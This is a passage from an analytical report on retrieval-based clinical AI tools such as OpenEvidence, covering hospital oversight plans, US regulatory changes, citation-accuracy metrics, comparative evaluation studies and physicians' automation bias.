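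The developer knows few of these local facts, and each clinician sees only a small share of the tool's answers. If one in every 10,000 answers contained an error, an average OpenEvidence user would meet one about once in 20 years, but a hospital with 500 such users would have about two a month. The hospital also holds the laboratory results and discharge records that could show whether the affected patients were harmed. These advantages help only if clinicians recognize the errors and report them to someone who collects the reports.

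A hospital that finds a problem can also disconnect the tool from its record system the same day, without waiting for the developer to agree that anything is wrong.

### What advocates ask of hospitals

The broadest US proposals are in the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, from September 2025. The Joint Commission accredits hospitals and other health organizations. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) has nearly 3,000 member organizations, including health systems, patient groups and technology companies. Their guidance covers all AI in health care, from billing to diagnosis, and gives hospitals these main tasks:

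- Appoint someone with technical expertise to lead the use of AI, and keep the hospital's board informed. This doesn't require a separate team.
- Before buying a tool, ask the vendor how it tested the tool, how it looked for bias, and whether it will test or adjust the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients.
- Agree in the contract who will monitor the tool.
- Test the tool regularly after that, check that it relies on up-to-date data, and check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than administrative ones.
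- Report harm and near misses confidentially to an independent organization that can share the lessons with other hospitals.

Shared reporting is particularly important for retrieval-based tools, because an outdated passage can reach every hospital that uses the product. One hospital might dismiss an odd answer about metformin, but a body that received the same report from ten hospitals would have good reason to suspect a problem in the corpus.

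All of this is voluntary, and the two organizations defend voluntary reporting as a way to avoid "stifling regulatory burden". CHAI (2025) announced that more detailed playbooks would follow, and then a voluntary certification open to more than 22,000 organizations. The original guidance is too general for a hospital to work out from it how many questions to test a tool with, or what result should lead the hospital to stop using it.

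Tu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Imperatives for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Clinical Nursing*, are more specific about retrieval. They recommend regular audits of the sources, version control, scheduled updates, and a formal way for staff and patients to give feedback. They also want hospitals to decide in advance who is accountable for errors. In their example, a tool retrieves the 2014 edition of a pressure ulcer guideline, which recommends turning the patient every two hours, although a newer edition favors a schedule for each individual. The nurse follows the older edition and misses the early signs of a deep tissue injury.

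Tu and colleagues give no source for this case, so it illustrates a risk but does not show how common that risk is. It still supports the argument for local review, because a nurse manager whose hospital had adopted the newer approach could have found the conflict with one test question.

### A plan for one tool

A mid-sized hospital that wants to connect a retrieval-based tool to its records might proceed as follows. The numbers are only illustrative.

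1. A pharmacist, a nurse and several physicians write 150 questions. They base 100 on problems that most hospitals share and 50 on local material, such as calls to the pharmacy and incident reports. They ask the metformin question in several versions, with and without the man's race, and with and without the fact that he already takes the drug.
2. The pharmacist compares the tool's sources with the hospital's 20 most-used protocols. If they conflict, a specialist decides which is out of date, because it may be the protocol.
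3. Two clinicians mark each answer separately. They record whether it is correct and complete, whether the cited source supports it, and whether acting on it could harm the patient.
4. A committee sets the permitted uses. It might allow literature searches and routine drug questions immediately, but not children's doses until someone has tested those separately.
5. With each answer, staff save the date and the versions of the product, the corpus and the local protocols.
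6. Staff repeat 30 of the questions every month. They also do so whenever the developer announces an update or the hospital changes a protocol or laboratory method.
7. Clinicians report suspected errors through the hospital's existing incident system, and one person passes them to the developer.
8. Before launch, the committee decides when it would suspend the tool. For example, it might stop all dosing questions if a dangerous error recurs when staff repeat the question, and disconnect the tool if the developer can't explain the error within a week.

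If the clinicians found no dangerous errors in 150 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, at the 95% confidence level. The plan is therefore a poor way to rule out rare errors. It is much better at finding local mismatches, because these tend to recur. If the tool does not account for the laboratory's change of equation, it will probably make the same error every time the issue arises, so one well-chosen question may reveal it.

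The rules for suspending a tool are a matter of judgment, since even the UK's AI Airlock found no clear method for deciding when to act. A hospital that sets these rules before launch at least avoids choosing them after its staff depend on the tool.

### What hospitals need from developers, and a federal rule about to end

A hospital can't carry out this plan well without information that only the developer has. It needs a dated list of the documents in the corpus, a record of the passages behind each answer, and a list of the tool's known failures. It also needs notice of changes to the model, the search or the corpus, so that it knows when to repeat its tests.

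A US rule has required some developers to provide part of this. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification program for health record software, and more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to the National Law Review. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, has had to give users 31 "source attributes", which the California Attorney General (2026) compared to a nutrition label. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds whether the tool uses particular demographic data, which is useful to know about software that estimates kidney function.

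ONC is now abolishing this requirement. It proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revising seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule of October 26, 2026, removes only 14 criteria but still drops the source attributes. Developers will also no longer have to show that they manage the risks of their predictive tools, as Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, and the old requirements remain in force until then.

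ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The government expects all the rule's changes together to save $1.55 billion, so that figure doesn't show how much the source attributes cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-system developers, welcomed several of the changes without singling out this one.

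Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers of this information were the hospital staff who choose tools and oversee their safety. A governance handbook for academic hospitals supports them by listing the source attributes, in *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, among the documents that a hospital must obtain before it accepts a clinical AI tool. Low use at the bedside is therefore weak evidence that the information was useless. ONC's reference to FDA also doesn't help with decision-support tools that are exempt from device regulation.

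The loss is smaller than it looks for retrieval-based tools, though. The requirement covered only tools supplied as part of certified software, so it never applied to an app on a doctor's phone. The 31 attributes also dealt mainly with how a developer had trained and tested a model, so a developer could probably have completed them all without revealing that its corpus contained the 2009 kidney equation.

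### The hospitals' own position on monitoring

Hospitals accept only part of the role that advocates propose for them. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (December 1, 2025), the American Hospital Association argued that vendors "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell". It wrote that hospitals continually assess their AI tools, but that the "black box" nature of many tools makes flaws harder to find. It asked FDA for standards requiring vendors to measure performance, set thresholds for further evaluation and keep users informed.

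But the association also asked FDA to make clear that these standards would not apply to clinical decision support. Its legal argument is sound for exempt software, but its practical argument is weaker. It said that hospitals often need such tools only for a short period, such as six months, and that monitoring requirements could delay them. This may be true of a small program written for one problem, but not of a general reference tool that hundreds of thousands of clinicians use for years.

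If the FDA accepted both requests, vendors would have to monitor regulated devices, but neither vendors nor hospitals would have a federal duty under these standards to monitor an exempt retrieval-based tool. The hospital's contract with the developer would then matter a great deal, but many clinicians use these tools without such a contract.

### Tools that doctors adopt themselves

The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI assume that a hospital chooses a tool, negotiates terms and then deploys it. Their guidance does not mention free tools that clinicians use on individual accounts, which is how OpenEvidence spread at Mount Sinai and elsewhere. When clinicians use a tool this way, the hospital has no log of their questions and no promise that it will be told before an update. If a doctor enters details that identify a patient, the hospital may also have no agreement with the company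 about how those details are handled.

Testing the free version is more promising than blocking the website on hospital computers, which would probably just move its use to private phones. Clinicians with accounts can put the same 150 questions to it, and the hospital can then tell its staff what it found and which uses it advises against. The hospital can also add a question about AI to its incident form. It still would not control the tool, but it would learn something about what its doctors are already using.

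The hospital could also offer a connected version that is more convenient than using a phone. OpenEvidence offers connections for free, which keeps the cost low, but hospitals often examine a product most closely when they have to pay for it. A hospital that accepts a free connection without the usual review does little more than officially approve a tool it hasn't tested.

Physicians in small private practices have no hospital to test tools for them. For these physicians, local validation by hospitals offers no direct protection.

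### Hospitals without the staff

If each reviewer in the plan needs ten minutes per answer, the first round takes 50 hours of clinicians' time, and the monthly repeats take another ten. A large academic hospital can manage this, but a rural hospital with one pharmacist may not. The American Hospital Association says that some rural and other safety-net hospitals may lack the staff to oversee AI, and that many have not deployed AI tools as a result, though it gives no figures. Doctors at these hospitals can still open a free app, so a staff shortage may lead to unreviewed use of AI rather than no use.

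One reply is that hospitals could share the testing. If each of the association's nearly 5,000 members spent 50 hours on the first round, the total would be about 250,000 hours, much of it spent on the same questions. A shared service could test the 100 common questions once and publish the marks, leaving each hospital with only about 17 hours of work on its 50 local questions. The UK's tests of SmartGuideline give this idea some support, because the improved version left out far fewer answers than the prototype. However, the developer ran those tests itself and did not measure whether patients did better.

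CHAI has since released its playbooks. In 24x7's *CHAI Releases Governance Playbooks*, an official of a South Carolina health-center association says the playbooks suit centers with limited capacity and shared services. This endorsement is encouraging, but it isn't a measured result.

Another reply is to rely on contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in the purchase agreement and again with every model update. For a retrieval-based tool, a hospital should add the corpus and its dates. A small hospital has little bargaining power, especially over a free product, but it controls access to its records and staff, which the developer wants. Mount Sinai used such access as leverage when it withheld patient data from OpenEvidence. Hospitals could bargain harder as a group, or copy terms that a larger hospital had already won.

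The clearest evidence that buyers can find problems by checking comes from a different kind of AI, used in a Medicare pilot called WISeR. Private companies in the pilot use AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. According to records that Nonalgorithmic describes, the government sent compliance demands to four of the six companies within three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, which means the reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. This was known only because both decisions were recorded, so the case supports keeping such records in hospitals too. But the buyer here was the federal government, which has far more power over a vendor than a rural hospital does.

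That difference is a good argument for public support. The American Hospital Association asks federal agencies to work together on training, technical assistance and possible grants for overseeing AI, but offers no evidence about which would work best. For retrieval-based tools, funding a shared question set would probably achieve more than separate grants to each hospital, since most questions about metformin are the same everywhere. Each hospital would still need someone who knows when its laboratory changed the equation.

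## Does citing sources make the answers reliable?

An answer can cite real documents and still be wrong. The article *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes between whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader intends to do. A list of references often shows only whether the sources exist.

### Four measures that can disagree

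Studies of retrieval-based tools mostly measure how well the search works, whether the cited sources support the answer, whether the answer is true, and whether it leaves out anything essential. A hypothetical reply to the metformin question shows how an answer can do well on some of these measures and badly on others.

Suppose the corpus contains three passages that a good answer needs: the label's kidney limits, the 2021 equation, and the advice to add a cystatin C test near a threshold. The search returns five passages. They include the label and the cystatin C advice but not the 2021 equation, and one of the others contains the 2009 equation. The model then writes three statements:

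1. Metformin is contraindicated below an eGFR of 30 (citing the label).
2. Starting it between 30 and 45 is not recommended (citing the label).
3. This man's eGFR is 31.2 (citing the page with the 2009 equation).

A pharmacist marks this against a reference answer with three essential points: the limit of 30, the current estimate of 28.7 and the cystatin C test.

| Measure | Formula | Result here |
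|---|---|---|
| Retrieval precision | Relevant passages retrieved ÷ all passages retrieved | 2/5 = 40% |
| Retrieval recall | Relevant passages retrieved ÷ all relevant passages in the corpus | 2/3 = 67% |
| Citation support | Cited statements that their sources fully support ÷ all cited statements | 3/3 = 100% |
| Factual correctness | True statements ÷ all factual statements | 2/3 = 67% |
| Completeness | Essential points in the answer ÷ essential points in the reference answer | 1/3 = 33% |

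Every citation is accurate, but the one false statement, the figure of 31.2, determines the answer to the question. That figure is wrong under both current US practice and the European recommendation.

Recall is hard to measure in practice because nobody can count every relevant passage in a corpus of millions, so researchers often replace it with coverage, the share of essential points that the retrieved passages support. Citation support ignores statements without a citation, so a tool could score well by citing only the statements that are easiest to support. The formulas also weight every statement equally, so a wrong dose lowers the score no more than a wrong publication date does.

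### From single statements to whole answers

A clinician reads whole answers, so a score per statement can make a tool look more dependable than it is. If the sources support each statement with probability p, independently of the others, then for an answer with n statements:

P(sources support the whole answer) = p^n

If an answer contains eight statements and each independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the chance that all eight are supported is 0.95^8 ≈ 0.66. About a third of answers would therefore contain at least one unsupported statement. For 95% of answers to be fully supported, each statement would need a 99.4% chance of being supported.

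Errors are probably not independent, because one bad passage can lead to several unsupported statements in the same answer. If 5% of statements are unsupported and each answer has eight statements, answers contain an average of 0.4 unsupported statements. If no answer had more than one, 40% of answers would be affected. If all eight statements were unsupported in every affected answer, only 5% of answers would be affected. The share of fully supported answers could therefore be anywhere from 60% to 95%, and measuring it requires counting whole answers.

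### Evidence that retrieval helps

The broadest evidence in favor of retrieval is a 2025 meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues in the Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association (JAMIA), which compared language models with and without retrieval on clinical tasks. It combined 20 studies, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025). The pooled odds ratio was 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53).

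Odds are the number of successes for each failure. A model that gets 70% of questions right has odds of 2.33. An odds ratio of 1.35 raises those odds to 3.15, or about 76% right. The same odds ratio raises a model that already gets 90% right to only about 92%. The benefit is modest and shrinks as models improve.

The average is also a poor guide to any particular product, because the pooled studies covered different tasks. A meta-analysis published in 2025 can't include current models, and the research it draws on has gaps. In a wider review of 251 studies of medical retrieval, Yang, Wong and colleagues found that almost half of those that described their evaluation used only automated scoring, and only 24 of the 251 addressed safety. Some automated scores measure how closely the wording matches a reference text, so "metformin is not contraindicated" would score fairly well against "metformin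 is contraindicated", even though it means the opposite.

The UK test of SmartGuideline also supports retrieval, but searching all of medicine is harder than searching a small, official corpus.

### How retrieval can make answers worse

The most detailed evidence against assuming that retrieval helps comes from Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They tested two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, on 100 real questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question with and without retrieval. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgments about the retrieved passages, the citations and the 800 answers.

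The search covered PubMed (a database of biomedical literature), clinical guidelines, textbooks, StatPearls (a medical reference), and Wikipedia. For each question, it gave the model the 16 passages that matched best. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported an essential point in the reference answer. Only 22% of the passages did, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 did. Together, the passages covered a third of the essential points. The search did worse on exam-style questions than on patients' questions, which the researchers attribute to the many details of history and symptoms in the exam cases. Tools that add a patient's record to the question may have the same problem.

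The models then chose poorly from the retrieved passages. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages available, and 41% of the retrieved passages it cited were relevant. For Llama, the figures were 28% and 43%.

With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no factual error fell from 68% to 62%. Llama's share fell by one percentage point, from 39.5%. The share of GPT-4o's individual statements that were correct fell by only 1.6 points, but the answers averaged about 20 statements each, so a small change per statement became a much larger one per answer. Both models' answers also became slightly less complete.

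Six points is 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately about what counted as a factual error, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. It is clearer that irrelevant passages caused it, since 94% of Llama's statements were correct when it cited a relevant passage and 86% when it cited an irrelevant one. The difference was smaller for GPT-4o, at 97% and 95%.

Kim and colleagues also tried two remedies, filtering out irrelevant passages and using the model's first answer as a new search query. Neither helped consistently alone, but together they raised Llama's accuracy on one set of exam questions by as much as 12 points above its level without retrieval. GPT-4o gained up to 6.6 points on the hardest set and nothing on three easier ones, where it already scored between 86% and 93%.

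These results conflict with the meta-analysis less than they seem to, because an average benefit across 20 studies is compatible with harm in some of them, and the same model can lose accuracy with a crude search and gain it with a better one. A developer therefore can't justify a product just by saying that it uses retrieval. However, the experiment did not cover commercial products or newer models, and a product with a curated corpus and a good ranking step may do much better than the standard method.

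### How often the cited sources support the claims

The best-known test of citation support in medicine is SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues published in Nature Communications in 2025. They asked language models medical questions and used another model to check whether the cited web sources supported the answers. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), between 50% and 90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even when GPT-4o used web search, about 30% of its individual statements were unsupported, so retrieval did not solve the problem, at least for that model.

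Researchers have since tested newer models, although with different questions and standards:

- *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations by GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 that pointed to real documents. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37% of cases and partly supported it in 47%. In the remaining 16%, it was the wrong paper. The models were working on unsolved research questions, which are harder to source than most questions in a clinic.
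- *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, all on medical questions. An automated checker found that the cited pages supported 47% of the 12,175 statements it could score. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. If these count as unsupported, the figure falls to 33%.
- *Med-V1* (2026) found that both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 produced fewer supported claims than human experts did.

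Human authors make such mistakes too. *Med-V1* also checked 57,000 citations in clinical guidelines and found at least 32 statements that the cited article contradicted. A tool that repeats a guideline may repeat one of these errors, and its citation would still pass any test of whether the guideline supports the answer.

The way models produce citations may partly explain why a model cites the wrong passage when it has the right one. In research summarized in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside a retrieval-augmented model and found that its decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. A well-placed citation is therefore not evidence that the model used the passage.

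One possible remedy is to show the clinician the exact words that support each claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well 14 models could do this, using 222 artificial questions about four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Every model received the same retrieved sections and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to each clinical claim. Software checked that the quotation was genuine, and a language model judged whether it fully supported the claim.

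Most of the models could quote accurately. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of them. The quotations fully supported 76% of claims for GPT-5.4 and 78% for GPT-5 mini, the best model. This test is stricter than SourceCheckup's, because the quotation has to prove the whole claim by itself. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the figure for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85%. Most of its claims had support in the guidelines, but the model had quoted too little of it.

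This is encouraging for developers, since software can add the missing words before the clinician sees the answer. The result also depends heavily on how citation support is defined. A cited document can support a claim even if the displayed quotation doesn't prove it, so a developer who advertises a high rate of citation support should specify whether it tested the document or the quotation.

### A test of OpenEvidence in triage

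Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, examined how well OpenEvidence judges the urgency of a patient's condition. They wrote each of 30 clinical scenarios with and without objective clinical data, making 60 vignettes. They then varied details such as the patient's demographics and comments that might sway the judgment, which produced 960 prompts, half of them clear cases and half borderline.

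OpenEvidence recommended a level of urgency in 449 of the clear cases and was right in 71.3% of them. It rated 12.5% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. It more often rated cases as too urgent, including 68% of those that people could safely manage at home.

Missing information had a large effect that the averages don't show. OpenEvidence underrated 25% of emergencies when it had no objective data and none when it did. It also declined to choose a level in 65 of the 960 prompts. All 65 described only symptoms and involved patients with no urgent problem. The results on missed emergencies are therefore reassuring for clinicians who have test results at hand, but much less reassuring for those who type only a short list of symptoms.

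An earlier study used the same vignettes to test ChatGPT Health, a product for the public, which underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. OpenEvidence did much better, but retrieval may not be the reason, because the products also differ in their models, instructions and intended users. The OpenEvidence study also tested only judgments of urgency, not whether the citations supported them.

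### The dispute over general and specialized tools

In June 2026, two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether OpenEvidence gives better answers than general AI models. The first, published by Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues in Nature Medicine on June 12, compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*).

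The researchers began with 500 questions from two public benchmarks: MedQA, which has exam questions, and OpenAI's HealthBench, which has open-ended health conversations. A panel of three AI models assessed the answers. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on the exam questions, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. It reports a wider gap on the conversations, where GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3%, Claude 77.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

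The journal's reviewers objected that general models had been trained on the answers to these public questions. In response, the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a group of 12 rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written it. The general models won again. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a Boston research center, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, were not involved in the study. Both told Spichak that this test was its most compelling part. Ghassemi added that the format favored general models because they write more fluently.

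Both companies rejected the findings. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and an apology, alleging "irredeemable methodological flaws" and an undisclosed conflict of interest. It says the paper appeared after it refused the researchers access to its software, which they wanted for a competing in-house product. UpToDate said the study used too small a sample, could not be reproduced, and lacked a rigorous clinical standard for right answers. Oermann replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the rules required.

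The complaint about reproducibility is fair, because the researchers released their scoring guide and sample questions but not the full set of 100. The complaint about public benchmarks is reasonable too, though it also applies to the perfect MedQA score that OpenEvidence's model Darwin achieved three months later. The alleged conflict of interest is a reason to have the study repeated independently, but it doesn't show that any of the scores are wrong.

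The other study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June. In it, 149 physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to questions in their own specialty. The answers came from OpenEvidence and three general models that could search the web: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

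The main measure was the "win difference", the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also ranked first on usefulness, source quality, ease of verification and completeness. In direct comparisons of accuracy between OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5, physicians preferred OpenEvidence 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 15% of the time, and rated the two about equal in the rest.

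OpenEvidence supplied the questions for this study, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although the researchers are not affiliated with the company and planned the statistical analysis in advance. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom only 1.2% completed the evaluation, and about half of the raters had OpenEvidence accounts. The tool still came first among raters without accounts, but by a smaller margin. Unlike the NYU team, Feng and colleagues released all the questions, answers and ratings, so others can check the analysis.

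The study provides little evidence about whether the cited sources support the answers, despite its scores for source quality and verification. In the main analysis, physicians saw the answers with the citations hidden. They spent a median of about two minutes comparing two answers on five criteria, which isn't enough time to open the sources. They also barely agreed on which answer was easier to verify, with an agreement score of 9% on a scale where 0% is chance. The comparisons also don't measure how often the answers are wrong, since OpenEvidence could win most of them either with excellent answers or because the alternatives are worse.

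A third comparison, from November, tested ten systems in Chinese, including OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6-sol and the Chinese medical model Baichuan-M4 (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*). Physicians broke the ideal answer to each question into separate criteria and linked every medical claim to a passage in a dated source. All ten systems correctly answered at least 97% of the multiple-choice questions about guidelines. But when they had to interpret a patient's complete laboratory report without being told what the problem was, the best score was 0.447 out of 1.

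OpenEvidence achieved that best score, but it came seventh on shorter cases that stated the question. On the laboratory reports, the ten systems averaged 0.77 for noticing the relevant findings and 0.17 for matching them to evidence. The second average is low partly because an answer that was right for the patient could still lose points for not naming the required source, usually a Chinese guideline, even though the prompts didn't ask for sources.

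| Test | Questions | Who graded | OpenEvidence's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature Medicine, benchmarks | 500 from MedQA and HealthBench | Three AI models | Behind all three general models |
| Nature Medicine, real queries | 100 based on physicians' queries | 12 physicians | Behind all three general models |
| Feng and colleagues, main test | 620 from OpenEvidence's users | 149 physicians, matched by specialty | First of four |
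| Feng and colleagues, second test | 187 from HealthBench | Physicians, by the same method | First of four, by less |
| Zhao and colleagues, short cases | 852 that state the question | Automated grader | Seventh of ten |
| Zhao and colleagues, laboratory reports | 365 that don't state the question | Automated grader | First of ten |

### Why the results conflict

The source of the questions may explain why the two studies disagree. According to Feng and colleagues, the real queries in the Nature Medicine study came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, while those in their own study came from OpenEvidence. Each kind of tool therefore did better on questions from its own users. Clinicians may take different problems to different tools. Rodman, for example, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

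This can't be the whole explanation, because the two studies' HealthBench results also conflict. OpenEvidence trailed by at least 14 points when AI models graded the answers in the Nature Medicine study, but it won when specialists compared answers side by side in the second study. Newer general models don't explain the reversal either, because those in the second study were the same age or newer and did worse. OpenEvidence may have improved between the tests, but it has no public version numbers that would let us check.

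The grading methods also differ. Under a scoring guide, answers earn credit for containing the points its writers expected, whereas a specialist comparing two answers can give credit for anything that seems useful. Length also matters. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and in the same study every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for more detailed replies, the models' scores rose by about 0.06 for every 1,000 characters.

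AI graders are a further source of disagreement. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude repeat the physicians' comparisons. The models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best but ranked the other systems quite differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. These results are a reason to give little weight to *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026), in which GPT-4o rated OpenEvidence and a specialized chatbot for long COVID about equal on 50 questions. However, GPT-4o gave three of OpenEvidence's answers the lowest possible score on at least one criterion, and a physician should review those three.

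Automated grading seems to work better when each decision is narrow. The grader that Zhao and colleagues used checked whether an answer met one specific criterion, and it matched the majority of three physicians in about 94% of 1,296 decisions. A hospital with a shared question set could reasonably use software to check whether an answer mentions the cut-off of 30, and have its clinicians judge whether the advice is safe.

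### Whether stronger general models remove the advantage

The value of retrieval is separate from the value of a specialized product. Stronger models probably gain less from retrieval on settled medical knowledge. GPT-4o gained nothing on the exams where it already did well, and the ten systems in the Chinese test got nearly all the guideline recommendations right. Retrieval should matter more for facts that changed after a model was trained and for documents that were not in its training data, such as a hospital's protocols.

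The product comparisons don't isolate this effect. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the general models could search the web, so they also used retrieval, but from a much larger and less selective corpus. OpenEvidence must have won because of something else, such as its choice of sources, its ranking, its instructions to the model or the way it presents answers. The researchers say that better instructions might improve the general models, which received the questions with little extra guidance. Rivals could copy some of these advantages fairly easily, though licensed journals would be harder to match.

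Ghassemi told Spichak that general models often overtake smaller specialized ones once they are large enough to absorb the specialist material. The evidence so far neither confirms nor rules this out for retrieval-based tools. In the Chinese test, OpenEvidence scored 0.449 overall, practically tied with the general model Kimi-K3 at 0.446, while Baichuan-M4 led both with 0.563. But OpenEvidence answered in Chinese, was graded against criteria drawn mostly from Chinese guidelines, and was tested through a website, while most of the other systems were tested through a programming interface.

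A cleaner experiment would test one current model without retrieval, with open web search, and with a curated medical corpus. The questions should include some whose answers changed recently, and independent specialists should check the cited passages as well as the answers. If the curated corpus made no difference even on those questions, hospitals would have little reason to prefer a specialized tool for its sources. Finding out whether patients do better would still require trials in actual care.

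## Can clinicians check the sources in practice?

If cited sources don't always support an answer, someone has to check them. Criterion 4 of the US exemption leaves this to the clinician. But a clinician who can open a source may not open it, may misread it, or may not notice that the answer left something out.

### From a working link to a caught error

Suppose the tool replies that the man's eGFR is 31.2, so he can stay on metformin, and cites a page with the 2009 equation. Four things have to happen before the clinician catches the error:

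1. **Access.** The link works and leads to a page that the clinician can read without paying.
2. **Opening.** The clinician clicks on it before acting.
3. **Understanding.** The clinician reads enough to see that the equation is an old one and that this matters.
4. **Noticing the omission.** The clinician realizes that the reply never mentioned the 2021 equation or the cystatin C test.

The chance of catching the error is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, using invented figures, that the link always works, 30% of clinicians open it, 80% of those understand the page, and half of those notice what is missing. Then 12% of clinicians would catch the error (1 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12). Encouraging clinicians to click would have a limited effect, because only 40% would catch the error even if all of them opened the source.

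In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the physician Sam Ashoo (2026) divides verification slightly differently, into three checks: whether the source contains the claim, whether the model interpreted it correctly, and whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. He considers the first check straightforward and the second slow, and doubts that anyone has time for the third. He also warns that a model's explanation of its own reasoning is also generated text and may not describe how it reached the answer.

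### Errors that look like evidence

Di Bello and Angioni (2026), in *Evidence-like error and physician responsibility in retrieval-augmented clinical artificial intelligence*, argue that citations can make a wrong answer more dangerous. In their view, physicians are wary of general chatbots but relax when a product cites journals and lays out its answers like a clinical reference. They often recognize gross errors, but an error in the language of evidence arouses less suspicion. Some of the errors they describe would survive a quick look at the reference list:

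- The tool cites a real paper about the right drug, but the paper doesn't discuss the use that the answer recommends.
- "May be considered" in the source becomes "is recommended" in the answer.
- The answer gives a dose but omits a contraindication from the next paragraph of the source.

They consider drug information especially risky because so much of it consists of exceptions, such as lower doses for people with poor kidney function.

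Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, call a related problem "apparent transparency". Citations make a reply look open to inspection, but it may still omit contrary evidence or hide uncertainty. A reply can mislead even when every statement in it is true. For example, "Metformin is contraindicated below an eGFR of 30, and the cited equation gives 31.2" is accurate but would lead the clinician to the wrong conclusion.

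Both articles are arguments rather than experiments. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) provide some experimental support in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. They trusted answers less when they checked the citations, either because checking revealed problems or because suspicious people were more likely to check.

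That experiment tested general question answering, and citations may sway clinicians less. No published experiment appears to have given clinicians the same wrong answer with and without citations, so it is plausible but unproven that citations make them trust errors more.

### What physicians do with wrong advice

There is much better evidence that wrong advice from a language model misleads physicians, even after training. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional references. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three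 of the six recommendations.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases would have fallen by about 28 points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Using the chatbot was optional, but about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

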